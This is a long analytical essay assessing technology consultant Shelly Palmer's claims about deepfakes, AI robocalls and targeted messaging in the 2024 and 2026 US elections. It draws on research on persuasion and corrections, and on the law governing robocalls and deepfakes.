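# Shelly Palmer on deepfakes, misinformation and AI in elections

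## Who Shelly Palmer is and how he came to write about deepfakes

Shelly Palmer is an American technology consultant, professor and television commentator who has written about deepfakes since 2018. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Palmer runs the Palmer Group, a consultancy that advises Fortune 500 companies on technology, media and marketing, and he is Professor of Advanced Media in Residence at Syracuse University's Newhouse School of Public Communications. His daily newsletter had more than 600,000 subscribers when he took up the post, according to Loughlin (2021), in *Media and Tech Thought Leader Joins Newhouse as Professor of Advanced Media*. At the time, he also covered technology for *Good Day New York*, the morning show on the local station Fox 5, wrote a weekly column for Adweek and commented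 regularly on CNN and CNBC.

Palmer's background is in entertainment. He took a degree in film and television at New York University but started out writing jingles for Meow Mix cat food and composing for television shows and channels, as Kurkjy reported in *Newhouse professor says adaptability is key in communications*. In the 1990s he patented systems that let viewers respond to a television broadcast. His training is therefore in media production, not computer science or the study of elections, and he writes about deepfakes as a practitioner assessing where media technology is heading. He titled the talk that Kurkjy covered "Everything You're Learning About Media and Communications Will Soon Be Irrelevant", with a promise to explain how to fix that. He tends to forecast upheaval in absolute terms like this and then tell the audience how to cope with it.

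Palmer sells advice on AI. He leads AI workshops for companies, offers executives a free online course on generative AI and runs briefings and tours at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas. Some of his posts on deepfakes also advertise this business. In April 2024 he warned about people who put synthetic influencers' faces onto other people's videos, then added a postscript inviting readers who wondered how to detect deepfakes, or what tools they would need to create them, to his AI summit for brand marketers. He wrote in the same post that the technology's evil uses far outnumber its benign ones, and he listed commercial video production, which is close to his clients' trade, among the benign. A consultant in this position gains more when executives believe that AI is changing everything quickly than when he tells them that a new technique has been slow to matter. His forecasts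 may still be right, but they need checking against independent sources.

Palmer also uses AI to produce his posts, and discloses it. The author's note under his articles ends with the sentence "This work was created with the assistance of various generative AI models." In July 2024 the note appeared under a post attacking a Google commercial that he thought encouraged people to let AI express their innermost feelings, and readers wrote in about the irony. He answered in *A Future We Won't Recognize* that he uses AI for preliminary research, proofreading, images and checking words, and that he "would never even consider" having it write a piece and calling the result his own. Of these uses, preliminary research calls for the most caution, because language models still get dates and details wrong.

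In the same answer Palmer called generative AI "a skills amplifier, not a skills democratizer". This conflicts somewhat with his warning at the top of the same newsletter that people with very limited technical skill could now produce thousands of fake political messages. His worry about forgery is mostly that AI lets unskilled people do it.

Palmer's posts are short, and many end by asking for replies, so it is easy to mistake his questions for claims. In *Normalized Deepfakes*, an August 2024 newsletter, he asked whether deepfakes had become normal and left the answer to his subscribers. He also stays out of party politics and has told readers that he has no interest in which side they take.

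### The terms, and how a fake is made

The word deepfake dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user who went by that name started a forum for pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Some experts now use it more broadly, including Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specializes in digital forensics. His testimony to the US Senate's commerce committee, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024), applied it to any text, image, audio or video that an AI system has synthesized automatically. The narrower sense, which requires a person who seems to say or do something, fits most political cases better because the harm usually depends on whose face or voice it is.

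A voice clone is a synthetic voice, built from recordings of a real person, that can speak any text. One way to deliver it is a robocall, an automated phone call that goes out in bulk; a robotext is the text-message equivalent. Misinformation is false information that people spread, perhaps believing it, while disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. The same clip can be both if an operative posts it knowing that it is fake and a supporter forwards it in good faith.

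Farid told the senators that by mid-May 2020, 28% of Americans believed Bill Gates planned to use COVID-19 to bring in compulsory vaccination with tracking microchips. That belief and others like it took hold without deepfakes or any other visual "evidence". Farid expected deepfakes to speed up disinformation campaigns.

Early hobbyists made face swaps roughly this way. They collected many pictures of two faces, say an actor's and a senator's, and trained a neural network on both. One part of the network, the encoder, learned to reduce a picture of either face to a short list of numbers that captured the expression, the lighting and the angle of the head. Two other parts, the decoders, each learned to rebuild a full picture of one of the faces from those numbers. To make the swap, the software encoded a frame of the actor talking and fed the numbers to the senator's decoder, which drew the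 senator's face with the actor's expression. The software repeated this for every frame, 24 to 30 times for each second of video. Voice cloning works similarly. A model trained on many speakers converts a short sample of one voice into numbers that describe how it sounds, then uses them to generate speech in that voice from any typed text.

People who make fake videos often combine a cloned voice with real footage. In what Farid calls a lip-sync deepfake, software alters only the speaker's mouth to match the new audio. He described this as a common way to impersonate celebrities or politicians for scams and disinformation.

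The biggest change since 2017 is that forgers need much less material. Farid said that inserting someone into a sexual image used to take thousands of pictures of that person, and by 2024 it took one. This exposed people who had never been famous, and presumably exposes school board candidates as well as presidential ones. In February 2023 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made a deepfake of himself from a photograph and 60 seconds of audio, though he did not find it completely convincing. WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* gives the cost and time in its title. By November 2024 Farid said that a voice clone needed 30 seconds of audio and that face swaps could run live in a video call.

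People are poor at spotting AI-generated faces and voices. Farid cited an experiment in which participants did no better than guessing when asked to tell AI-generated faces from real ones. A second group did only slightly better after training. With voices, listeners took a clone for the real speaker in four cases out of five, and they recognized AI-generated speech as artificial in only three out of five. These figures measure how well people judge by sight or sound alone, whereas a voter who meets a clip online can usually also consider other evidence, such as who posted it and whether any news organization has confirmed it. Still, there is a lot of material to judge. In October 2026, Farid estimated that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*.

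### The essays of 2018 and 2019

Palmer recalled in August 2024 that making a deepfake in 2017 required so much technical skill that nobody needed to take deepfakes more seriously than other doctored pictures. Within a year "transformer and diffusion networks were emerging", he wrote, and he concluded that a massive change in behavior was only months away. The subject got his "undivided attention" in October 2018.

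This account probably simplifies what happened. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, existed by 2018, but diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise from corrupted ones, did not produce convincing images until some years later. The realistic synthetic faces of the late 2010s came from an older method, the generative adversarial network. As Farid describes it, one network (the generator) starts from random pixels and produces an image, which another (the discriminator) compares with a large stock of real faces. Whenever the discriminator can tell the difference, the generator adjusts and tries again, until the discriminator can no longer distinguish its output from real faces. Someone following the field in the autumn of 2018 would have seen this method and the face swaps from Reddit, which were enough to justify the worry, even if the technology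 that later let everyone make fakes was largely a different one.

Palmer began his essay "Deepfakes: The Dawn of the Post-Truth Era" by claiming that for about 200,000 years people have relied on their eyes and ears to separate truth from lies. He predicted that faking audio and video would become as easy as applying an Instagram filter, and argued that nobody would then be able to tell what was true.

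The Instagram comparison is a forecast about the skill and cost of making deepfakes, since a person can apply a filter without knowing how it works. It would follow that nobody could tell what is true only if people judged recordings solely by how they look and sound. But people can also consider who made a recording and whether other sources support it. Readers mostly judge text this way, and they still learn a good deal from it even though anyone has always been able to type a false sentence.

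The 200,000 years also support the argument less than they seem to. Photography is about two centuries old and sound recording is younger, so for nearly all of that time people knew of distant events only because somebody told them. Deepfakes threaten recordings, which are a rather recent kind of evidence, and don't affect what people see in the room around them.

A smaller version of Palmer's worry still holds despite this objection. Recordings inform viewers, but they also keep speakers honest, because a politician who knows he is being recorded has a reason not to deny tomorrow what he says today. If any recording might be fake, that check weakens, even for voters who never see a deepfake. This would be a real loss for elections, though a much smaller one than if nobody could know what is true.

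In August 2019 Palmer returned to the subject with "Deepfakes 2.0". He discussed a demonstration at DEF CON, the hackers' conference in Las Vegas, where the Democratic Party had shown a deepfake of its own chairman, Tom Perez, as a warning about the coming campaign. He then imagined nation-states running half a million fake accounts before the 2020 presidential vote to sway the election through what looked like the opinions of ordinary people.

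The demonstration and the scenario involve different dangers. Reporters can call Perez about a fake of him, and he can deny it on television within the hour, but an invented citizen has no real counterpart who can come forward. No single post from such an account has to be striking, or even false, because the deception is about how many people agree. These accounts are not deepfakes in the narrow sense, although Farid's broader definition would cover the synthetic faces and text they might use.

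The idea had a precedent in the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had paid staff to pose as Americans online before the 2016 election. Palmer added scale by assuming that software could do the staff's work. The figure of half a million is part of his scenario, not an estimate of anything he or others had observed. But he gave the scenario a date, which makes it easier to check than the 2018 essay. He continued to pursue the theme, and by 2024 he was warning of "hyper-targeted" messages that bots would deliver.

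Palmer gathered these thoughts into a short white paper, *What You Need To Know About Deepfakes*, in November 2019. On its download page, he again opened with the 200,000 years and wrote that technology such as deep learning was "on the verge" of making it impossible to know whether what people see and hear is real. He treated false recordings as a separate problem from the rise of fake news, which he set aside after noting in parentheses how difficult it is to do anything about it.

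Palmer also discussed deepfakes on television in September 2019, July 2020 and November 2022. The first segment aired between "Deepfakes 2.0" and the white paper, the second about four months before the presidential election, and the third in the month of the midterms. He had been covering deepfakes for more than five years by early 2024, when he wrote *We Can't Fix Political Deepfakes*, which discussed a clone of President Biden's voice that was used to urge people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

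## What Palmer said deepfakes would do to elections, and what happened

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice used one of his favorite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey," and falsely suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who specializes in getting out the vote, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to produce the recording. Kramer said he spent about $500 in total, Ramer reported in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (2024). New Hampshire's attorney general gave an early estimate of between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

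Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, worked out which software had produced the voice. Voice generators leave small regularities in the sound that listeners don't notice, so Pindrop cut the recording into quarter-second pieces and compared them with the output of known generators. The closest match was ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning startup then worth more than $1.1 billion. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, as Palmer told his readers.

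Biden, who was not on the ballot, won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Kramer cited this as evidence that he had not suppressed turnout. The evidence is weak, since Biden could have won easily and still lost some votes to the call, but his margin of more than 50,000 votes was about twice the highest estimate of the number of calls. Kramer said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI, and estimated that his $500 had generated $5 million worth of media coverage. If that is even roughly right, many more people heard about the fake through the news than received the call.

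Between January and August 2024, Palmer made four claims about what deepfakes would do to politics. No posts by him about political deepfakes have turned up from 2025 or 2026, so the 2026 midterms test views he held more than two years earlier.

### Getting a candidate "un-elected"

In February 2024 Palmer wrote that AI is more certain to get a candidate "un-elected" than elected. The best-known political deepfakes of the time fit this claim because they made candidates appear to say damaging things. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) mentions two fake recordings. In one, a Chicago mayoral candidate seemed to condone police violence. In the other, a Slovak parliamentary candidate seemed to discuss election fraud and raising the price of beer. The Chicago candidate lost in 2023, and the Slovak candidate's party came second that year. Both races were close, though, and nobody has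 shown that the recordings decided either of them.

Campaigns in 2026 behaved as if they agreed with Palmer. AI appeared almost exclusively in attack ads, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The most prominent target was James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video, labeled in tiny type, in which a deepfake of Talarico read his old social media posts aloud, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). In June Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, paid six figures for a campaign that included a depiction of Talarico in a dress, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children.

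In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, Tuquero (2026) compared the Citizens for Sanity ads with Talarico's record. The song made him appear to favor changing the gender of everybody's children, although he had said that same month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad showed him unrolling a welcome mat at the border for men with tattoos and guns. Talarico had said the border should have a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock. Together, the group's AI ads got roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, which may count the same viewer several times.

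Other campaigns used the same approach. In Georgia, Representative Mike Collins, a Republican then seeking Jon Ossoff's Senate seat, released a deepfake in which Ossoff cheerfully said he knew farms only from Instagram. In Kentucky, an ad in the Republican House primary depicted Representative Thomas Massie in a romance with two left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and showed the three of them walking, dining and laughing together. The ad opened with a notice that it was satirical and made with AI.

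It is much harder to tell whether any of this lost the targets votes. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* that viewers who know an ad is synthetic may still come away with negative feelings about the person in it. This is plausible, since attack ads have long used unflattering pictures that few viewers mistake for neutral reporting.

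But AI can also hurt the candidate who uses it. In an experiment, Scott Brennen, a researcher at New York University, and his colleagues showed people political ads with and without AI labels. Brennen told Marketplace, in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), that the labels lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate behind the ad. The effect was small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label, and it appeared only when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or to no party. A Republican who uses AI to attack a Democrat would therefore risk losing some goodwill among Republicans, but not among Democrats.

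Talarico's campaign bet on a larger backlash. In one ad, he walked through a warehouse of televisions playing the attacks on him and said he didn't have to use AI because the truth about his opponent, Ken Paxton, was bad enough. Another carried the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI", as Shuham reported in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, also thought Paxton had taken an unnecessary risk with his own AI version of Talarico and would have done better to use the real quotes alone.

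Palmer's claim has held up well as a description of how campaigns use deepfakes. But its comparison of what AI can do for and against a candidate is nearly impossible to test, because the public can see a deepfake of Talarico in a dress but can't see much of the help AI gives campaigns. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists were using AI that year to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war and to scan social media for shifts in opinion.

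### Thousands of messages, each fitted to a voter

In late July 2024, Elon Musk shared a video on X, formerly Twitter, which he owns, that imitated a campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. A clone of her voice described her as the "ultimate diversity hire". The video's maker had labeled it a parody, but Musk left the label out of his post. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* pointed out that Facebook and Twitter had faced pressure from Congress five years earlier over doctored videos in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to slur her words, and that the owner of one of those networks was now posting deepfakes himself.

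The video prompted Palmer to warn, in *A Future We Won't Recognize*, about unskilled people making such messages by the thousand. He expected that AI would write "hyper-targeted" messages to suit each recipient, that bots would deliver them, and that they would be "stunningly effective". This updated his 2019 scenario of half a million fake accounts.

For the forecast to come true, somebody has to make the messages, get voters to pay attention to them and then change voters' minds. Making them is now the easy part, but people did it less in 2024, and less deceptively, than Palmer's warning suggested. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* covers cases from elections around the world that year, and in about half of them nobody intended to deceive. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it at meet-and-greets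 to read out what he typed. Most of the deceptive cases could have been produced cheaply without AI.

Foreign propagandists seem to have reached a similar conclusion about cost. Microsoft's threat analysts reported in August 2024 that nearly all of them had tried AI content but that many had gone back to older tricks, such as putting a trusted logo on false information.

Getting attention is harder. Jackson and Conroy interviewed nine people in campaigns, technology, research and philanthropy, then surveyed a wider group of experts about hypothetical risks. Many interviewees brought up political texts, which campaigns thought had worked well in 2020 but voters were treating as spam by 2024. One said of robocalls, "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter."

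Over four months in the spring of 2024, a company called Civox made hundreds of thousands of AI robocalls for about a dozen campaigns, including that of Matthew Diemer, an Ohio Democrat running for Congress. People answered fewer than one in ten calls, and the rate was no better with a human voice. Most people who answered Diemer's calls hung up within seconds, according to The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024).

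An example with invented but generous numbers illustrates the effect on a campaign's returns. Suppose a campaign places 100,000 calls, 8% of people answer and a quarter of those stay on the line. That leaves 2,000 conversations. If the AI changed one vote in ten, which would be an extraordinary rate, the campaign would gain 200 votes. Because the calls cost so little, it could place ten million instead and gain 20,000 votes, which can decide a state. But by then voters would presumably ignore AI calls the way they now ignore political texts.

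The evidence has moved most in Palmer's favor on the last step, changing minds. In 2024 Jackson and Conroy cited research in which headlines by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did slightly worse than human ones unless a person edited them. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI had out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

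How an AI tries to persuade people matters a great deal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against the user's position on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

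A 21-point shift deserves to be called "stunning", even though it concerned a policy and people usually hold on to their choice of candidate more firmly. But it came from people who sat through an argument with a chatbot, and bots that slip messages into a feed are closer to the stealth version, which barely worked. Republican operatives may be moving toward the stronger method. One told Axios in April 2026 that AI agents would in future phone voters and try to persuade them, though the agents would still need voters to stay on the line.

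These results also do not establish that tailoring a message to its recipient adds much, which was the distinctive part of Palmer's claim. Earlier studies of narrowly targeted political ads had mixed findings. Jake Teeny, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, says in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* that a feed shaped to one person's tastes, speech patterns and values is becoming more realistic but does not exist yet.

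### Normal fakes and subtle ones

On August 18, 2024, Donald Trump and others began posting images that purported to show Taylor Swift and her fans endorsing him, according to DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024). When Trump posted a deepfake for the second day running, Palmer noted that it already had more than 76 million views and asked whether deepfakes had become normal. He wrote in the same post that "blatant, outlandish nonsense" interested him less than authentic-looking propaganda that would gradually affect what people believe and do.

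In 2024 the answer to his question was mostly no, at least among professionals. Harris's campaign allowed AI only for "productivity tools" such as data analysis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump posted a fake Taylor Swift image* (2024). The consensus afterwards was that nobody had used AI widely to deceive voters in the general election. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reached the same conclusion from its own archive of examples, though the archive offered only glimpses of what campaigns had done. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told PolitiFact for *Not the AI election* that he thought the alarm itself had helped to limit the harm. If he is right, the lack of widespread deception in 2024 does not fully count against Palmer and others who raised the alarm.

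Spending on AI-made ads rose sharply between the 2024 and 2026 elections, mostly by groups affiliated with Republicans. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns and their allies spent about $50,000 on such ads in 2024. It had identified 33 for the midterms in May 2026 and at least 164 by September 4, when spending on them stood at just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The estimate passed $137 million in October. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that the final total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) had predicted that one side would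 dominate.

Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, attributes the change partly to President Trump. In a study her organization published in November 2025, campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and public would react. But Trump's administration routinely uses AI imagery, which Linzer told Tuquero was "a really normalizing force". For example, official White House accounts had shared an AI image of Trump as the pope.

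These totals measure spending, and a campaign can spend a lot on an ad that persuades nobody. They also cover much that is not a deepfake. In Alabama's Republican primary for lieutenant governor, one candidate ran an ad in which an AI raccoon claimed to be his opponent's pet. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) gives a separate count by the software vendor Surfshark, which includes only election deepfakes reported in the news media. It lists 235 incidents in 46 countries, 87 of them in the United States. The earliest aimed at voters date from 2020, in India and the US, and there were few in the next two years. A count like this grows when reporters cover deepfakes more, as well as when people make more of them.

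Neither count reliably includes the subtle fakes that worried Palmer. The Wesleyan researchers find ads by following news stories, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visuals that look artificial. These methods miss a fake that nobody reports, labels or notices, and the researchers say their figures are an undercount. The undercount could be large, since *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer.

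The subtle cases that came to light suggest that Palmer was worried about the right thing. In January 2026, a White House account posted an altered photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota that darkened her skin and showed her in tears. Representative Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat, drew criticism for a Texas Senate primary ad that used AI to enlarge her crowd. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during California's June primary, someone used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting to support fraud claims. Gardner and Cleland (2026) write in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence of this kind.

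Viewers can recognize a fake of Talarico singing as a joke, but fake footage of a counting room offers no such clue. It can make people doubt that the result was honest, whatever they think of the candidates. Still, Palmer may have dismissed the outlandish fakes too quickly. If O'Connor is right that ridicule has a lasting effect even on viewers who know it is fake, the Talarico song could have done damage without deceiving anyone.

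### Whether people believe whatever they want

Palmer responded to the January 2024 Biden robocall by saying that the problem "has nothing to do with technology; people will believe whatever they want to believe," and that "there are no technological fixes for the willfully ignorant." Palmer added that people who hear facts that contradict their story usually answer "Yes, but…" and carry on as before.

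The robocall is an odd example of this. Its lie was about voting rules, and few Biden supporters would have wanted to believe that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Those who believed it did so because it seemed to come from the president. Palmer mentioned a New Hampshire voter who recognized Biden's voice but realized the call was a scam after getting better information.

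Research on corrections mostly contradicts him as well. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants. On average, people moved toward the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. Political scientists had suspected that correcting a partisan's false belief could strengthen it, but Wood and Porter found no correction that reliably did so.

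Palmer has a better case about votes. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people misleading claims that Trump had made about crime and jobs in the 2016 campaign, and gave some participants a correction. Trump's supporters who read the correction held more accurate beliefs afterwards but liked him just as much. "Yes, but…" is a fair summary of that result if the "yes" means that they sincerely accepted the correction.

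Technology can also do more about stubborn beliefs than Palmer allowed. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that answered their particular reasons with evidence. Palmer might well have called these people willfully ignorant, but *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, though most kept some of it.

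His pessimism also seems to conflict with his claim six months later that hyper-targeted messages are stunningly effective. If people believe only what they want to, such messages cannot be that good at changing their minds. Both claims can be true only if the messages work by telling people what they already want to hear, and so get them to vote, donate or pass the message on. Jackson and Conroy similarly write that deceptive content is often less useful for persuasion than for getting audiences to repeat what they already believe. The Knight review's advice to look at the demand for misinformation more than its supply fits this explanation.

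Corrections only help if they reach people. Jackson and Conroy consulted experts who expected the national press, where many swing voters still get their news, to expose a fake of a presidential candidate quickly. The experts worried more about local races, because so many local newspapers have closed that a fake of a county official might circulate until election day without any reporter checking it.

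## Why Palmer expects laws on robocalls and deepfakes to fail

A law could in principle stop a fake before anybody has to correct it. Palmer doubts that new laws will. The argument in his July 2024 newsletter about the Harris video has more to do with incentives than with technology. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law already restricts bulk political calls and texts.
2. Hardly anyone enforces the restrictions.
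3. Politicians keep sending the messages because they work.
4. Phone companies and the vendors who send the messages profit from them.
5. Messages written by AI will work better still.

Palmer concluded that laws against AI messages would be as ineffective as the laws against messages made without AI. Passing them sooner or wording them better won't help much if the people who write the rules gain from breaking them and the companies that could block the messages earn money by carrying them.

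In February 2024 Palmer had argued separately that domestic law cannot reach foreign states or freely available AI models. Even an honest, well-funded regulator would face that problem.

### What campaigns may legally send

Many robocalls and bulk texts are legal, though Palmer called them "patently illegal". The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), and how it applies to a political message depends on the kind of phone, how the sender dials and whether the recipient has consented. The national Do Not Call list covers only sales calls, so it doesn't apply to political ones.

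| What the campaign uses | To a mobile phone | To a home landline |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded or artificial voice | Only with prior consent | Up to three calls in 30 days without consent |
| An autodialer, for live calls or texts | Only with prior consent | No consent needed for live calls |
| A person who dials or sends by hand | No consent needed | No consent needed |

Most of the dispute has been about what counts as an autodialer. Congress defined it as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* the Supreme Court had to decide whether the generator requirement applied to storing numbers or only to producing them. Noah Duguid had received texts warning him about logins to a Facebook account he had never had. Facebook's system took his number from a stored list. If storing and dialing numbers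 were enough, that system would be an autodialer, but arguably so would any smartphone. In 2021 the Court ruled unanimously for Facebook, holding that the equipment must use such a generator either to store the numbers or to produce them.

Campaigns normally text people from lists, such as voter files. After *Duguid*, software that texts from such a list is usually not an autodialer, so a campaign can text thousands of people without asking them first. A campaign still needs consent to play a voice clone to someone's mobile phone, however it dials the number, because the decision did not loosen the rule on artificial voices. Palmer was close to right about robocalls to mobile phones and mostly wrong about texts.

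Palmer's *FCC Proposes New Robotext and Robocall Rules* (August 2024) quotes a page by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies and broadcasters. According to that page, political texts from an autodialer require consent, but "Messages sent manually can be sent without prior consent." Palmer offered the passage as proof that such rules don't work ("We know how well this works"). It also suggests that many of the texts annoying him broke no rule.

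A different version of the incentive argument can still hold after this correction. Perhaps politicians don't need to ignore the law, because they have left gaps in it. Congress could have rewritten the definition of an autodialer after 2021 but did not. However, courts protect political speech more strongly than sales talk, so a tighter law would be legally risky even if Congress wanted one.

The trade association for political consultants sued to overturn the ban on robocalls to mobile phones, and the case, *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*, reached the Supreme Court in 2020. The Court struck down an exception for people collecting government debts but left the ban in place, including for consultants. Palmer's view of the consultants' motives would lead us to expect the lawsuit, but not its failure.

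It is less clear whether the messages work. In *Get Out the Vote*, Donald Green and Alan Gerber collect decades of field experiments and find that recorded calls do little or nothing for turnout. Campaigns may send bulk messages simply because they are cheap, and a vendor who charges by the message earns the same whether or not anyone reads it.

### What a penalty has to do

Palmer illustrated the penalties with a block of 10,000 phone numbers, ending in 0000 to 9999. At $500 per message, the sender would owe $5 million. At $1,500, the maximum for a willful or knowing violation, the total would be $15 million. These are damages that recipients can sue for, not government fines. Dialing a block in order is the kind of sequential dialing that remained illegal after *Duguid*, but campaigns have little use for it because it would reach children, businesses and people in the wrong district.

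Whether penalties this large deter a campaign depends on how likely it is to have to pay them. If a campaign expects to gain *B* from an illegal batch of messages and has a probability *p* of paying a penalty *F*, breaking the law is worthwhile when *B* is greater than *p* × *F*. Suppose the batch is worth $20,000. With a $5 million penalty, breaking the law is worthwhile only if the chance of paying is below 0.4%, or one in 250. With a $15 million penalty, the chance would have to be below about one in 750.

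So Palmer's argument holds only if enforcement is close to nonexistent or the sender can't pay. Campaigns often can't, since they try to spend everything by election day. If this campaign has $40,000 left when the judgment arrives, its real penalty is $40,000, even if a legislature doubles the damages. The chance of paying would have to exceed 50% to deter it.

The government's record of collecting robocall fines supports Palmer's view. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. The commission cannot itself sue to collect an unpaid fine and has to refer the case to the Justice Department. Private lawyers have been much more active, filing well over a thousand TCPA suits a year, mostly against businesses, which have money and are easy to find.

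Political callers are sometimes punished too. Before the 2020 election, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, two conservative activists, sent robocalls telling voters that the police and debt collectors would use information from mail ballots. The FCC fined them $5.1 million in 2023 for making 1,141 calls to mobile phones without consent, or $4,500 a call. They also pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio, where a judge ordered each of them to spend 500 hours registering voters. Almost none of this required a law about AI or elections.

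### The Biden robocall in court

The Biden robocall is the best test of Palmer's prediction because so many authorities pursued it. On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the TCPA. The ruling made clear that callers needed consent to play one to a mobile phone.

The FCC acted quickly by interpreting an old statute, the TCPA, instead of waiting for a new one. In *Deepfakes Are Never Going Away*, written the previous autumn after Tom Hanks disowned a fake dental advertisement, Palmer had wished for rule-makers who could match the pace of engineers, but added, "I do not have high hopes." The FCC's interpretation has been less secure since 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial judges need not follow the commission's reading of the TCPA.

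The FCC punished Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, under another old law, which prohibits deceptive caller ID. The calls displayed a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. In September 2024 the commission fined him $6 million, or 12,000 times what he said the calls cost him. There is no public sign that he has paid.

New Hampshire also prosecuted him. At his trial in June 2025, he faced 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary amounted to a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that he had impersonated no candidate because Biden was not on the ballot and the message never gave Biden's name. After hearing the evidence at length, the jury acquitted him on every count. The case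 is a poor example of a law that nobody enforces, because the state tried hard to convict him, though under statutes that didn't fit the facts well.

The FCC had more success with Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls onto the phone network. American phone companies attach a digital signature with one of three grades to each call they originate. The top grade means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the displayed number. Lingo gave the fake Biden calls the top grade without checking. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $1 million and verify its customers more carefully.

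The profits that Palmer cites as a reason to expect nothing from phone companies also give the government something to threaten, because a company that wants to stay in business can't ignore a regulator the way a lone consultant can. The same applies to ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice. Palmer compared its written rule against abusive cloning to telling "a preschooler with a box of crayons not to draw on the furniture." The rule alone didn't stop Kramer, but soon afterwards the company also began blocking attempts to clone the voices of leading candidates in the United States and Britain.

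Palmer's forecast was more accurate about the FCC's next step. In August 2024 the commission proposed to define AI-generated calls, require callers to disclose them and make sure that people who consented to automated messages knew these might include AI. He called the proposal "mostly nonsense". For texts, the proposal relied on the same autodialer test that most campaign software already passes, so even a final rule would have missed many of the messages he received. The commission took comments but issued no final rule before its leadership changed in January 2025, and it has not issued one since.

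A companion proposal on AI in political ads on television and radio also stalled. GZERO Media's *Deepfake disclosure is coming for politics* called the proposal the first of its kind. Brendan Carr, who became the FCC's chairman under Trump, had voted against it. The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules, saying in September 2024 that the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a candidate or party applied whatever technology the offender used.

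### State laws against deepfakes

States passed laws while federal agencies hesitated. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to hurt a candidate or sway the result. California followed a few months later with AB 730, which covered media distributed "with actual malice", according to MIT's *What can we do as a society?*. In April 2023, they were still the only two states with laws on deepfakes of candidates, according to Michigan Public (2023). About 20 states regulated AI in political content by mid-2024, according to GZERO Media, and 28 had laws on election deepfakes when the midterm year began.

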